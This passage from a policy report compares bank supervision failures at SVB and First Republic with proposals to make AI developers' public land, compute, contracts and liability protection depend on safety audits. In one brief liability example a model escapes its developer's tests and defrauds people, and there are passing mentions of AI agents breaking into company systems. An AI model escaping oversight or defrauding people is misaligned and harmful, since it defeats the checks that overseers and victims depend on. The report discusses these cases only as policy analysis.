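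| June 2022 | Federal Reserve analysts list SVB's parent among companies with the highest unrealized losses on bonds | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| August 2022 | First downgrade since at least 2017 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| November 2022 | Examiners call the bank's interest rate models unreliable | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| February 2023 | Staff tell the Federal Reserve's governors that unrealized losses had reached 110 percent of capital the previous autumn | 3 | 3 | 2 |
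| March 10, 2023 | SVB fails | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The grade for sensitivity to market risk, which covers exposure to interest rates, was 2 the whole time. Examiners decided in November 2022 to lower it to 3 but planned to wait until the first quarter of 2023 to tell the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, staff confirmed that plan at a meeting in January and noted that the liquidity grade could later go up or down.

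On March 8 SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and on March 10 they tried to withdraw another $100 billion.

Examiners had found many of SVB's problems, but supervisors were slow to turn those findings into ratings. SVB and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as similar companies had. During the review that began in September 2021, examiners proposed lowering the liquidity grade and discussed lowering the management grade. Officials postponed the ratings for six months to collect more evidence, partly because another team had given SVB good grades only a few months earlier. A draft enforcement agreement took more than seven months to write, and the bank failed before receiving it.

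The earlier team had kept the management grade at 2 because SVB was profitable and its weak controls had not yet caused losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls this "a backward-looking perspective" and argues that the definition of a 3 already allowed a downgrade.

Supervisors were also slow to adjust to SVB's size. Scheduled supervision hours for the company fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020 while it was growing fast. A Federal Reserve planning tool developed for small banks recommended 2,880 hours on SVB's lending in 2020 and only 50 on its liquidity. Yet the Federal Reserve reported that its staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision programs "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

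Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting. According to the review, this was partly due to policies adopted under an earlier vice chair for supervision, although the effect of the policy change is hard to judge. Michael Barr, who held that job when he led the review, may have been inclined to find fault with his predecessor. But the inspector general, who works independently of the Board, also concluded that supervisors should have lowered the ratings earlier.

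### What a better rating system would have changed at SVB

The downgrade to 3 had little effect on SVB's access to support, since it could still get primary credit at the discount window. The main consequence came in September 2022, when the company lost its "well managed" status and could no longer make certain acquisitions. If SVB's other scores had matched those of the large bank in the earlier worked example, the lower grades would have raised its premium by about 0.9 basis points, or roughly $17 million a year. The FDIC estimated in May 2023 that the failure would cost its fund about $16.1 billion.

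SVB's immediate problem was that it was not prepared to borrow. It had not tested its access to the discount window in 2022, and it lacked the collateral and operating arrangements to raise enough cash quickly. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. The readiness test the FDIC proposed in 2026 is designed for selling a failed bank, but a test like it would at least check this kind of preparation.

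Fixed rules might have exposed the problems that examiners were slow to act on, but those rules had become weaker. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and unrealized losses on some of its bonds would have reduced its reported capital by $1.9 billion. The review points out that the bank might have stayed smaller to avoid those rules. A stress test would have been less useful, because SVB's first one was not due until 2024 and interest rates fell in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022.

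The case also bears on the argument over the management grade. Management was the only component examiners had lowered to 3 before SVB failed. When they did so in August 2022, they still thought the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds reduced its risk. Under the FFIEC's 2026 proposal, they would have had to show that weak management created material financial risk, and they might not have downgraded it. But most of the open findings concerned governance and controls, and many of them were about information technology. Supporters of the proposal could fairly reply that examiners who spent less time on cybersecurity and vendor contracts might have looked harder at the bonds.

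### First Republic's late downgrade

First Republic Bank lent mostly to wealthy households, often through large mortgages at low fixed rates. Like SVB, it had doubled in size within a few years and depended heavily on uninsured deposits. But the FDIC, its main federal regulator, rated it well, giving it a composite rating of 2 and a management grade of 1 in every annual report from 2018 on. In the report issued in May 2022, the FDIC raised the bank's liquidity grade from 2 to 1.

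In August 2022 examiners learned that the bank's estimated losses from a rise in interest rates were far beyond the limits its board had set. At the end of the year, the bank calculated that a further rise of 2 percentage points would wipe out the economic value of its equity. Its directors decided only to keep watching the problem. The FDIC did not change any of the bank's ratings until depositors had run.

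| Date in 2023 | Event | Composite | Discount window program |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | SVB fails; customers withdraw about $25 billion from First Republic | 2 | Primary credit |
| March 13 | They withdraw about $40 billion more | 2 | Primary credit |
| March 16 | Eleven large banks deposit $30 billion to show confidence in the bank | 2 | Primary credit |
| March 31 | First downgrade | 3 | Primary credit |
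| April 24 | The bank reveals that it lost over $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter | 3 | Primary credit |
| April 28 | Second downgrade, after more than $10 billion of further withdrawals in three days | 5 | Secondary credit |
| May 1 | California's regulator closes the bank | | |

On March 31 the management grade went from 1 to 3 and the liquidity grade from 1 to 4. Both downgrades reflected a run that had already happened. The composite rating worsened only to 3, the worst rating at which a bank can normally get primary credit.

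The next downgrade left First Republic unable to borrow more, because it moved the bank to secondary credit, for which the Reserve Bank deducts more from the value of collateral. Suppose a bank has pledged loans worth $100 billion and borrowed the full $75 billion that primary credit allows. If the Reserve Bank will now lend only 65 percent of the loans' value, the bank is $10 billion over its limit and can't borrow more. According to the FDIC, the change eliminated First Republic's remaining capacity to meet withdrawals.

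The condition took effect only when officials had given up on the bank. A composite rating of 4 on March 31 would normally have moved the bank to secondary credit a month earlier, and it would probably have been closed then. Officials may have been right to wait, since the bank had a plan to shrink and raise capital, and withdrawals had slowed. But the plan failed, and the bank's rating had kept emergency credit available to it in the meantime. It is unclear whether waiting raised the cost. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits, so uninsured depositors would not have lost money in May whether they had left in March or stayed. The FDIC put its loss at $15.6 billion.

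The FDIC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed chances to act and to downgrade First Republic before it failed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *IG Report* (2023). In its own review, the FDIC also found that the liquidity grade was too generous. It said earlier action would have made the bank more resilient but couldn't say whether it would have prevented the failure. The mistake differed from the one at SVB, where examiners saw serious weaknesses but were slow to lower the ratings. At First Republic, examiners made only 16 safety recommendations in five years and took no enforcement action.

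### Protecting uninsured depositors

The insurance limit is also a condition on support, and the government waived it within a weekend. On March 12, 2023, the Treasury secretary invoked the systemic risk exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, which had failed that day. The FDIC could then protect all depositors at both banks, including companies with many millions of dollars above the $250,000 limit, but shareholders were not protected.

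Neither the depositors nor the banks had paid for this protection. Banks pay premiums on a base that includes uninsured deposits, but the FDIC had never set its rates to cover a promise to repay them. The same day, the Federal Reserve announced a new program that would lend against the full face value of bonds, even if their market value had fallen. Only institutions that qualified for primary credit could borrow, so supervisory ratings still mattered, but the collateral terms were much more generous than usual.

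The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of a systemic risk exception from the banking industry through a special assessment. According to *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection* (Felton, 2025), a memo to the FDIC's board, the FDIC charged banks based on their uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 and exempted the first $5 billion at each banking organization. It collected 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters and reduced the rate to 2.97 for the eighth, with payment due in March 2026.

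For example, a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would pay on $20 billion. It would pay about $6.7 million in each of the first seven quarters and $5.9 million in the last, for a total of about $53 million. A bank with $5 billion or less of uninsured deposits would pay nothing.

As of September 30, 2025, the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors had cost $16.7 billion. It had been on course to collect $16.9 billion from banks, so it cut their last payment to bring the total into line with the estimate. The final cost depends partly on a lawsuit in which the successor to SVB's parent company claims $1.71 billion that the parent had on deposit at the bank. If the FDIC wins all or part of that case and has collected too much, it will deduct the excess from the paying banks' ordinary premiums. If it has collected too little when it finishes winding up the two failed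 banks, it will charge the paying banks once more.

The assessment kept the cost away from taxpayers, and it was somewhat fair, because banks with many uninsured deposits had the most to lose if the runs had spread. But the banks that caused the loss had failed and could not pay. A surviving bank rated 1 paid the same as one rated 3 with equal uninsured deposits, and neither could reduce its bill, because the FDIC used balance sheets from before the crisis. The assessment could discourage banks from relying on uninsured deposits, but only if they expect the FDIC to use the same method again.

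Regulators did not use the exception when First Republic failed. The ordinary insurance fund covered the cost, and all insured banks pay into that fund, including the small banks that were exempt from the special assessment.

### Failures that never happened

SVB kept the best liquidity grade for months after examiners found basic faults in how it managed liquidity, which shows that ratings can be late. But cases like this can't be used to estimate how often ratings are late, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong.

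Suppose 200 banks develop dangerous weaknesses. Examiners downgrade 150 of them early, and all 150 raise capital or sell risky assets in time. Examiners miss the other 50, and two of those fail. Investigators studying the two failures would find late downgrades in both, although examiners had acted in time at three quarters of the weak banks. The two reports might look the same if examiners had caught only 10 of the 200.

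Outsiders can't fill in the missing cases, because ratings are secret and a bank that recovers after a downgrade has no reason to mention it. The Capital Purchase Program came closer to a fair comparison because researchers could find out about many refusals as well as approvals, but nobody recorded all the banks that regulators had persuaded to withdraw.

The effect of stricter conditions is equally hard to know. If examiners had lowered SVB's rating to 4 in 2021, its managers might have sold bonds while prices were still high. After a downgrade in early 2023, the loss of primary credit might have brought on the run sooner. The Federal Reserve's review warns that one failure isn't enough to determine how much the managers, the rules, the supervisors or the unusual conditions of 2022 were to blame. Finding out would require regulators to release old, anonymized ratings for every bank that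 came close to a threshold, not just those that failed.

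## Proposals to tie public computing power, sites and contracts to AI safety audits

AI developers get public help in the United States, but hardly any of it depends on how safely they build their models. In early 2025 the government planned to attach security and testing conditions to leases of federal land, then dropped the plan within months. The main bills now in Congress would regulate developers directly instead of offering them something in return for meeting safety conditions. Defense contracting is the most promising place to apply conditions like those for banks, because the government is the buyer and can set its own terms. But in 2026 the Pentagon used that power against a developer that refused to remove restrictions on its model.

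### Federal land for data centers

On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for very large AI data centers and lease them to developers. The developers would pay the full cost of building and running the data centers and bring in enough clean power to match their use. They would also have to secure the sites and work with the government to evaluate the national security risks of models developed there.

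These conditions would have worked best before a developer signed its lease. Once a company has put billions of dollars into a building it can't move, evicting the company for a bad test result would waste the investment and might cut off its customers. A Reserve Bank avoids this problem by making overnight loans to weak banks. Smaller penalties, such as higher rent or a limit on expansion, could make a lease more flexible.

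President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before any developer had leased a site under it. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, speeds up permits and proposes loans, grants and tax incentives for data centers. A project can qualify by costing at least $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and it doesn't have to meet any standard for testing AI models.

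The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists this order in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* among the signs that a bailout has already begun. It also counts direct investment in AI companies, tax credits and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. "Bailout" seems the wrong word, since the institute defines it as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures help companies expand. But the government could have attached safety conditions to each of them.

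The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar exchange in its 2025 plan for "special compute zones". The government would speed up permits and help with financing for groups of data centers that use several gigawatts of power. In return, developers would have to protect their models much better against theft, especially by foreign governments. A developer could meet this security condition while its models remained dangerous to the people using them.

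### Public computing power

Graduated terms would suit computing time better than land, because a government can provide computing time in small amounts and stop at short notice. Existing programs don't use it this way. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives researchers free access to computers and AI models. Its first call for proposals favored work on safe and trustworthy AI, but it selected projects by topic and merit and didn't grade the applicants' own safety practices.

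California came closer in 2025 with SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it does not make access to the cluster depend on a developer's safety record.

A public cluster that copied the discount window might have terms like these.

| Result of the safety audit | Access to the cluster |
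|---|---|
| No serious faults | 90 days at a time, for any purpose |
| Serious faults that the developer is fixing | One week at a time, for repairing and testing existing models but not for training larger ones |
| Critical faults | Only what it needs to secure or shut down a dangerous model |

The middle row, like secondary credit, rules out growth. A developer that failed an audit would keep the means to fix its models, so auditors might be less afraid to fail it.

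But the cluster would matter least to the companies with the most powerful models. If a developer has the equivalent of a million chips, a government offer of 10,000 more would add only 1 percent to its computing power. A university or startup might rely on the cluster for nearly all of its computing power.

### What civilian agencies ask of their suppliers

Federal agencies also buy AI products, under rules that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, such as a system whose output largely decides whether someone gets a public benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system and make sure people can intervene. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

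These rules test how an agency uses a model, so a developer could guard its unreleased models badly and still sell a chatbot that passes every check. The rules also exempt national security systems, which are likely to include some of the most dangerous uses.

In December 2025 the same office added a condition on political neutrality. Suppliers of language models must agree to contract terms that require their models to be truthful and free of ideological bias. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A safety condition could use the same procedure, which is gentler than an immediate ban because it gives suppliers time to fix faults. But the rule also shows how easily a government can use its purchasing power for goals other than safety.

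### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The company barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

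On February 27, after negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products in defense work. The government had previously associated that label mainly with foreign adversaries.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use Claude in either of the forbidden ways. They argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that a supplier that might object mid-operation would be a danger.

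Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. It also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can legally buy scattered data about Americans, and a model could assemble it into a detailed picture of a person's life. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the Pentagon's threats contradictory because officials had talked of both labeling the company a security risk and compelling it to supply Claude.

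Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. It accepted the lawful-use wording but said existing law and its technical safeguards would prevent the same abuses. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar term in March.

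The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments should decide how the military uses what it buys, but it could have acted on that by choosing another supplier. The designation went much further, because it also affected Anthropic's business with other companies. By contrast, when a Reserve Bank moves a weak bank to secondary credit, it doesn't tell other banks to stop dealing with that bank.

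The dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, and no auditor had failed Anthropic or passed its rivals, so it is weak evidence on whether audits would make good conditions for contracts. It is much better evidence that a developer can lose government business by keeping safeguards, and that a competitor may be ready to take the contract the same day.

### The November 2026 framework

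*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document that names no author, would make defense contracts depend on safety testing. It compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous germs and weapons, for which the government assesses the hazard and then requires safeguards to match.

First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would write a public scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

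Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's hazard level. The document cites the supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear plants among its precedents. The examiners would deal only with national security and would have no say over business decisions or content moderation.

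Unlike a CAMELS rating, a hazard level on this scale would describe how dangerous a model could be, not how well its developer manages the danger. For example, a model that could help design a biological weapon might be at the highest level even if its developer protected it perfectly. A government that refused contracts to every developer with such a model would exclude the most capable companies, however careful they were. The useful condition is that examiners find the safeguards good enough for the hazard.

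The examiners would cover advanced developers, including those that did not want public support. Only the last part of the framework sets conditions on contracts. It would require a written risk assessment and independent testing before AI is used in high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented its product could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm.

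The framework has no equivalent of secondary credit. It describes tests before deployment and penalties after misconduct, but no restricted use for a model with moderate faults. The Pentagon could, for instance, keep such a model away from weapons but let it summarize documents under close monitoring while its developer fixed the faults. Without an option like this, an official who urgently needs a model has a strong reason to pass it despite its faults.

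The document is only a proposal, and adopting it would greatly change what the Pentagon asks for. In the dispute with Anthropic, the department wanted fewer limits on how it could use a model. Under the framework, it would have to refuse models it wanted to use.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

The current administration has asked developers to let the government test their models, but has not offered land or contracts in exchange. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are then supposed to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

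The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners. This omission matters for the comparison with banks because early access to a powerful model is a benefit, and the order in effect sets conditions for that access without publishing them. However, those conditions apply to the companies that use the models, not to the developers.

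*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalized the testing framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into several companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Banks can at least read the definition of each rating and learn their own grade. Some secrecy is easier to justify for AI, because a detailed list of cyberattack tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The government could still publish how it decides without publishing the tests.

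The order might bring developers some business. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the order directs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help other agencies get defensive tools, possibly including frontier models. This part of the order is separate from the tests, but an agency that wanted to reward cooperation could buy only from developers that had taken part in them.

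The tests may be less voluntary than they look. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill, which would require approval before a model's release, as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach. If that is right, developers already treat the government's consent as necessary, although no published rule sets out what they must do to get it or what happens if they refuse the tests.

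### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the checks on a developer would depend on its size.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
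| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. Licensed private organizations would carry out the assessment, which is meant to catch this. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), such an organization would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

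The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a bank's capital is 5 percent of its assets. Two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a model passes, because they might put different values on a medical breakthrough or a small chance of disaster.

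A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The fine for a violation that lasted a year could reach $365 million, which would be about 22 percent of yearly revenue for a developer just above the $5 billion threshold but about 1 percent for one that earned $35 billion a year. The secretary of commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

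In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July bill as still in committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still relies on independent organizations to verify safety and contains no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes.

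Two competing bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous models. Like the FRONTIER Act, both would give the government power over what developers may do, whether or not they receive public support. A developer that failed a FRONTIER Act audit could keep its federal site and contracts unless another rule took them away.

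### How the terms compare

| | Benefit | Standard | Who verifies | Cost of failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | Lease of federal land | Secure site; evaluation of models' national security risks | Federal agencies | No lease | Revoked in July 2025 |
| Special compute zones | Faster permits and help with financing | Strong protection against theft | The government | No special treatment | Proposal |
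| Science foundation pilot | Free computing time | Merit and topic of the research | Reviewers | No computing time | Running since 2024, without a safety gate |
| Civilian purchasing rules | Contracts | Testing of high-impact uses; political neutrality | The agency that buys | End of use, sometimes with removal costs | Binding rules from 2025 |
| Pentagon's lawful-use terms | Contracts | No extra limits on lawful use | The Pentagon | Lost contracts; in Anthropic's case, a risk designation | Policy since January 2026, disputed in court |
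| November 2026 framework | Defense contracts | Safeguards that match the hazard level | Federal examiners and independent testers | No deployment; penalties for hiding risks | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 | None promised to developers | Classified tests of cyberattack ability | The NSA | No formal penalty | In force, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Own safety framework; adequate protection | Auditors and licensed organizations | Fines or suspension of a model | Bill |

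Most of these arrangements resemble the FDIC's yes-or-no decision to insure a bank more than the discount window's graduated terms. The civilian purchasing rules are a little more flexible, because agencies can grant waivers and give suppliers time to correct faults.

The discount window depends on examiners rating a bank before it asks to borrow. If the government audited AI developers only when they applied for a contract or a site, officials would have to choose between a long delay and a hurried check. The framework's resident examiners would avoid that problem because they would already know the company.

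### Small developers

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05 percent of that revenue, and one with $50 million 10 percent. The small company may also need the public support more. Industry critics of a draft FRONTIER Act complained of its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

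The sponsors answer that the bill exempts small companies from these duties. In a statement published by the Office of Jay Obernolte, a supporter argues that tying coverage to large investments in AI leaves smaller innovators free to build new technology. This is a good answer for most startups, but a company's finances are an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model and earned only $40 million would escape the yearly audit. Under the July text, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper methods let smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

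Exempting small companies from audits is also harder to defend when the government is giving them support. If a small company gets public computing power without an audit, the government may be funding the risk it wants to control. It could instead pay for the audit as part of the support, and audit only projects large enough to produce a dangerous model.

### Political misuse

An official who can refuse a contract on safety grounds might refuse it for political reasons while citing safety. Anthropic's supporters see the Pentagon dispute as an example of this danger. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the new regulator without a Senate vote. A developer that had offended the administration might reasonably doubt it would get a fair hearing.

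Proponents usually respond by dividing the work among different bodies. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's evaluation standards. These centers don't depend on money from the developers, and they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private organizations, and its July version would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether those organizations were independent of the industry.

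Outside assessors would make it harder to disguise a political decision as a technical one, because officials would have to overrule a written finding. But federal agencies would still make the final decision under the Federation's plan. None of these proposals would have settled the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions, because the Pentagon openly objected to the company's terms and did not need to invent a technical fault. A law that let agencies decline to buy from a developer over its safety restrictions, but barred them from penalizing it further, would address that case more directly.

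### Developers that can afford to refuse

A condition on support has no force if a company doesn't want the support. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million of profit a day. If a test delays the release by 30 days, the developer gives up $300 million. A government contract that pays $200 million in total, before costs, can't make up for that. The developer would lose much less if the test ran during its normal preparations for the release.

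This is partly why many advocates prefer legal duties. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asks for mandatory, independent audits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for a law requiring government tests of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft would face these tests itself, though a company of its size could handle them more easily than most of its rivals.

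Developers would have more reason to accept conditions on support if the government offered something they can't readily buy, such as intelligence about foreign hackers. *After Mythos*, a set of security proposals from the think tank IAPS, recommends a voluntary service in which the NSA would help frontier developers and data centers detect threats. The government could require a security audit in return, but the developers that failed would be the ones that most needed the help. It would make more sense to give every developer basic warnings and reserve closer cooperation for those that accept an audit.

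Public contracts and sites may be most useful while Congress is still deciding. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. An agency about to sign a contract can ask for an independent test now and cover the extra work in the price.

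## Proposals to condition or price legal and financial protection for AI developers

Even the largest developers might accept conditions in exchange for legal protection, because they are rich enough to turn down government contracts but can still be sued by people their models harm. Such protection is also the closest parallel to deposit insurance, since it moves losses away from the company that could have prevented them. A liability shield leaves those losses with the victims, while a state indemnity shifts them to taxpayers and lets the state charge a fee.

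### What lawsuits fail to deter

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that one of its models causes a disaster costing $100 billion. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking, because it would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year. But the developer goes bankrupt once it has paid $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $250 million a year on average, which is $50 million less than the precaution costs.

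Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay all the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests the possible scale of damages with estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No developer could pay the larger sum. Developers therefore have a kind of moral hazard even without government protection, for the same reason that the owners of the imagined bank preferred to gamble.

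### Certification in exchange for a shield

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Developers could opt in by choosing one of these bodies, which would audit them every year against published safety and security standards. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for injury or damage caused by customers who misused its models.

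For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If a model escaped from the developer's own tests and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before.

The private body could withdraw the shield from a developer that broke its standards, and the shield would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. The commission could also revoke the license of a negligent private body, which would remove protection from every developer that body had certified. Ball wants this threat to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. The rules for banks are much more targeted, since moving one bank to secondary credit doesn't affect the others. If one body certified half the industry, the commission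 might be as reluctant to revoke its license as regulators are to close a very large bank.

Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and AI has even more uses. Negligence law asks whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, but almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. Without a liability shield, Ball expects judges and juries with no technical expertise to write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reach them. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the most blameworthy one.

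These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits will set sensible standards, but they don't settle who should pay the victims. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. But his plan includes no compensation program, so the hospital would have to recover its losses from a criminal who might be penniless or impossible to find.

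Ball also describes weaker versions. The shield might cover only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, which would leave developers liable for larger harms they could still afford. Or the law could create a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

### How California's shield disappeared

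California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar exchange. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a much broader liability shield than Ball's. Certification would have protected the developer, and anyone else who used the model, against all claims for personal injury and property damage except those for intentional misconduct.

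The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Such a company would also have a reason not to look for faults, because ignorance would help show that it meant no harm. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to win them. Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

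The legislature weakened the shield in stages.

| Version | Who certifies or audits | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | A rebuttable presumption that it took due care |
| January 2026 | Private bodies chosen by a new state commission | Certification, with no stated legal protection |
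| Law signed in September 2026 | Auditors approved by a state agency | An audit that courts can consider as evidence |

In the first three versions, a certifier could withdraw its approval from a model that no longer met its requirements. In the 2025 versions, the attorney general could also revoke a certifier's status, for example after a certified model caused significant harm.

Under the final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026), a completed audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't determine the outcome. Audits are voluntary, and the agency has until 2028 to set its requirements for auditors. Auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

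This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California had asked for. They argued that courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of care, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. But developers now have much less reason to sign up. The trade group TechNet had already complained that the January version lacked clear incentives, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

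Citizen Portal reports that a draft bill provision would still offer developers a legal shield, in the form of a rebuttable presumption for those who complete an independent review. Fathom has welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act, which offers developers no shield.

### A state indemnity with a risk-based fee

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government commit to paying for AI disasters too large for private insurers, and charge developers for this coverage. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the amount of computing used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

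Trout's case for charging AI developers for government insurance resembles the case for charging banks. A government can't convincingly promise to refuse relief after a catastrophe, so it already provides free insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout also argues that making the program mandatory would prevent adverse selection, in which the safest companies stay out and leave the insurer with the riskiest ones.

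Nuclear power offers a precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a US nuclear accident. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that. Under the same limits, the government would pay $86.5 billion of the cost of a $100 billion AI disaster. The nuclear program has made a modest profit for the government, but that doesn't show the fees were high enough, because no US accident has come near the government's layer.

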